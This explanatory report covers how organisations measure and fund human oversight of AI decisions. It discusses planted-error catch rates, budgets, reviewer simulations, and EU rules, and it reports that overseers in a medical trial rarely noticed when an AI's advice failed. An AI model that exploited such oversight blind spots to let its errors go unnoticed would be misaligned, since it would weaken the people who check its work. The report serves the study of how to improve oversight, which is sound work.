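The organisation can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many its overseers correct, much as airports insert images of fictional threats into X-rays of real bags. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends this to any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard. The system's own past mistakes make the best planted errors, since invented ones may be easier to spot. Before the outputs go out, someone has to remove any planted errors the overseers missed. Planting too many makes errors more common than usual, so overseers may seem more alert than they normally are.

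Wrongful overrides are cheaper to measure, because the organisation only needs to re-review outputs that overseers changed.

### A worked budget

All the figures in this example are invented. An office's AI decides 400,000 applications a year and gets 3% of them wrong, or 12,000. Ten overseers review half the applications, chosen at random, at five minutes each. They see 6,000 of the errors and catch 60% of those, or 3,600, which leaves 8,400 uncorrected. They also wrongly change 0.2% of the correct applications they review, which adds about 390 errors and means that about one in ten of their changes is wrong.

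The table prices five options over three years. It also shows what happens if the overseers become less alert when the AI improves.

| Option | Effect | Cost | Escaped errors prevented | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test applicants for overseer jobs | New recruits catch 75% | $4,500 | 1,025 | $4 |
| One training course | Catch rate rises to 72%, then fades | $20,000 | 1,260 | $16 |
| Software that sorts the queue | Overseers see 75% of errors | $90,000 | 5,400 | $17 |
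| Better AI | Error rate falls to 2.4% | $120,000 | 5,040 | $24 |
| Better AI, less alert overseers | Catch rate also falls to 50% | $120,000 | 3,600 | $33 |
| Refreshers and courses for new staff | Catch rate stays at 72% | $39,600 | 900 more than the course alone | $44 |

The course takes 40 hours and costs $2,000 per person, including cover for the lost time. It prevents 720 errors in the first year. But three of the ten overseers leave each year, and those who stay forget roughly 30% of what they learned, so about half the benefit disappears annually. To keep all of it, the office has to train three new people a year and give everyone two hours of practice a month, which costs $13,200 a year. Averaged together, the course and its upkeep cost $28 per error prevented, but the upkeep is much more expensive than the course.

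Testing applicants is the best value, but the office has only three vacancies a year, so it can't buy more testing. Testing also reduces the benefit of training, since a recruit who already catches 75% of errors has less to learn.

Buying one option changes what the others cost per error prevented. Once software sorts the queue, overseers see more errors, so the course costs $11 per error prevented and its upkeep $29. The better AI now costs $30 per error prevented, because overseers would have caught more of the errors it removes. If overseers become less alert, it costs $67. With $200,000, the office could pay for the applicant tests, the queue software, the course and its upkeep, and have $45,900 left. That would cover two audits of 1,500 applications each, one before the changes and one after, which would cost about $40,000 in total at 20 minutes per application and $40 an hour.

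The office should try the course before paying for all of it. Five overseers could take it first while the other five wait. With about 240 planted errors in each group, or 48 per overseer, the trial would detect a rise from 60% to 72% about four times in five. That calculation ignores differences between overseers, so the office should also compare each person's score with their earlier one. If trained overseers spoil another 0.1% of correct applications, the first-year benefit falls from 720 errors to about 530.

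The ranking depends heavily on the number of applications. If the office receives ten times as many and still has ten overseers, the course prevents the same 1,260 errors, because the overseers can't review any more applications than before. The better AI prevents about 70,000, at less than $2 per error. Severity matters too. If a few kinds of error cause most of the harm, the office should measure harm instead of counting errors, and plant more of the serious ones.

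### Changing the AI and the reviewers separately

Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP allows a cleaner comparison of the two investments because it changes the AI's performance and the reviewers' performance one at a time. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. In the data, 26 states and Washington, D.C. met that threshold.

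The simulated AI reads each case file and flags possible errors before payment. It flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file, such as a wage copied wrongly from a pay stub, but it can't detect a job that the applicant never mentioned. Reviewers then correct 80% of the real errors flagged. In a second arrangement, they then also search unflagged cases, starting with those a statistical model ranks as riskiest. Each time they search one part of a case, they have a 50% chance of finding and correcting the errors there.

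| Assumptions | Brought below 6% by flags alone | By flags and searches |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% | 21 | 27 |
| Searches succeed 80% of the time | 19 | 27 |

When reviewers check only flagged cases, better detection by the AI and better correction by reviewers have the same effect, because the share of visible errors corrected is the detection rate multiplied by the correction rate. With both rates at 80%, reviewers correct 64% of visible errors, and raising either rate to 100% increases that share to 80%. When reviewers also search unflagged cases, poor correction does slightly more harm than poor detection, because a search may still find an error that the AI missed, but reviewers don't return to a flagged case that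 they failed to correct.

The kinds of error the AI could detect mattered more than how reliably it flagged them. Flags alone brought 14 of the 27 below the threshold assuming the AI could detect a narrow range of errors, and all 27 assuming a broad range.

Better searching also made the AI less valuable. To reach the threshold, searches without AI flags typically cost about seven times as much as the combined arrangement at the original 50% success rate, but only 2.8 times as much at 80%.

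Chohlas-Wood simulated these results from assumed rates and did not test a real AI or real reviewers. The simulation also leaves out the costs of developing the AI and training reviewers, so it can't show which improvement is the better use of money.

### When a review also teaches

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models reviews that correct a case, give the reviewer practice and supply feedback that improves the AI. In the model, four cases arrive in each period, and each needs correct answers at three stages, such as a technical, a financial and a legal check. The AI handles every stage, and a specialist can review one stage of one case per period.

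Let e be the AI's chance of an error at a stage, h the specialist's chance of correcting an error there, and k the cost of a review. If the specialist reviews stage 1, the expected number of correct cases, less the cost, is

4(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃) + e₁h₁(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃) − k.

The first term is the number of cases that would be right without review. The second is the chance that the review rescues a case that is right at the other two stages. At the start, e and h are both 40% at every stage, and a review uses resources worth k, or 0.083 of a case. The first review rescues only 0.058 of a case on average, so it is worthwhile only as training.

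After each review, the specialist has a 25% chance of moving up a skill level, which raises the share of errors they correct from 40% to 65% or from 65% to 90%. Each successful correction has an 80% chance of lowering the AI's error rate at that stage, from 40% to 25% or from 25% to 10%. Better reviewers therefore improve the AI faster. While the AI's error rate is 40%, a review has a 12.8% chance of lowering it if the specialist is a beginner and a 28.8% chance if the specialist is at the top level.

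Heydari calculated the best way to assign 30 periods of reviews and found a simple rule that does almost as well:

1. Review the stage with the least accurate AI.
2. If there is a tie, choose the stage with the most capable specialist.
3. Stop when the AI at every stage is as good as it can get. In the last period, review only if the expected correction is worth more than it costs.

The best assignment produced 29.15 correct cases, compared with 26.30 when the organisation chose stages at random. Both figures subtract review costs and count later cases slightly less. Because people and the AI learn under either arrangement, the 11% difference measures the value of adapting the assignment to what they have learned so far, not the value of training.

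Heydari also compared the best adaptive assignment with the best schedule fixed in advance. Adapting produced 2.53 more correct cases when both people and the AI could learn, 1.04 more when only the AI could, and almost none when only people could. These figures depend on invented learning rates and on the assumption that a case fails if any stage is wrong. Still, an office that returns corrections to its AI supplier should count the later improvement as part of what its overseers achieve, provided the supplier uses the corrections.

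### When the AI knows what the overseer knows

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a different connection between the two investments. In their theory, the benefit of AI advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using the advice badly. They study people who treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, the mistake radiologists made when they and the AI read the same X-ray.

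The result depends on the overlap and the AI's precision. The overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The AI's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more accurate AI has a higher precision. The table uses the formulas to show which arrangement has the smallest expected error when the person's precision and the precision of their background knowledge are both 1.

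| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When a person and a weak AI share more than half of their evidence, the AI's advice makes the person's judgments worse, because the person counts the shared evidence twice. Once the AI is strong enough, it does better alone than the person does with its advice, however much evidence they share. This would never happen if people combined the evidence perfectly, because they would always have something to add. Amin and colleagues conclude that training or interfaces that reduce double counting would keep people useful alongside a stronger AI.

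They also suggest training AI to predict what people miss. The theory doesn't predict how much a course can reduce double counting, so a trial would be needed to find out whether one is worth the money.

### Overseers who don't notice a failing AI

In the best-known review of this research, published in 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments on combining people and AI. As Heydari summarises the results, people with AI did much better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. Results varied considerably between tasks. The average doesn't show what training would add, but an organisation can make the same comparison with its own overseers. If the AI alone does better than trained overseers with its help, more training has to close that gap before it can justify having them oversee every case.

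Overseers also have to notice when a system that used to work begins to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each read that an AI was 96% accurate, then classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with its advice. The advice was actually right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

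Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Experience did not affect the results.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's advice, a safeguard that Pesapane recommends for mammograms and Mitchell and colleagues for AI agents. But in the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but they became less confident in them and often changed correct answers to match the AI.

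The participants had no training in overseeing AI and no feedback, so the trial can't show whether training would have helped. The AI also failed faster than most real systems would, and in the last block the sound and the picture came from different recordings, which may have confused participants. Schlicker and colleagues recommend testing dedicated training and argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to spot a malfunction.

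Recording people's first answers could still be worthwhile, because an organisation can compare them with the AI's. Suppose overseers are right 75% of the time on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. On yes-or-no questions, they will agree 70% of the time with an AI that is 90% accurate. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, agreement will also fall to 50%. A chart of agreement would show that something had gone wrong, even if none of the overseers noticed.

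### Skill loss and the price of practice

Using AI can also erode the skills that overseers started with. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after they began using AI during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the change and 22.4% of the time after it. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

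A randomised comparison would be more convincing, and Heydari describes one, a field experiment with students. Those who used an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it, but worse than a control group once it was removed. A tutoring version with guidance from teachers largely avoided this loss. The design of a tool can therefore affect how much practice its users need later. In *Chest auscultation*, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) suggest that doctors sharpen their hearing by comparing what they hear through a stethoscope with the AI's interpretation.

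An organisation whose overseers lose skill this way has to pay for practice every year, as pilots' employers do. In the worked budget, two hours a month for ten people cost $7,200 a year. If the practice must be done without AI, some of it can serve as blind re-review, in which overseers decide applications from the audit sample without seeing the AI's answers. This maintains their skill and helps measure the AI's error rate. The office would still need experts to settle the cases where the overseer and the AI disagree, and to check a sample of those where they agree.

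### What EU law requires of overseers

EU law makes some spending on overseers compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The system itself must enable overseers to understand what it can and can't do, and to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much (European Commission, *Article 14*).

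These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 respectively.

The same law weakened a broader duty on employers, which covers staff who work with any AI system. Employers previously had to ensure that these staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The European Union now requires employers to take measures to support it, but they don't have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains.

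None of these provisions sets a minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily show whether oversight is effective. An employer could therefore keep a certificate for every overseer without knowing whether any of them catch errors. The share of planted errors that overseers catch would be much better evidence of competence.

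The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* criticises the law for assuming that overseers stay competent while the AI takes over the work that maintains their skills. It recommends requiring overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system, and giving them regular practice without it. The criticism about skill loss is fair, although the duty to provide necessary training and support could reasonably include refreshers.

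The law also requires organisations to monitor high-risk systems and to suspend one if they have reason to think using it as instructed may create a serious risk. If overseers notice a failing AI as rarely as the participants in the heart-sound trial did, an organisation that relies only on their reports may suspend it far too late.
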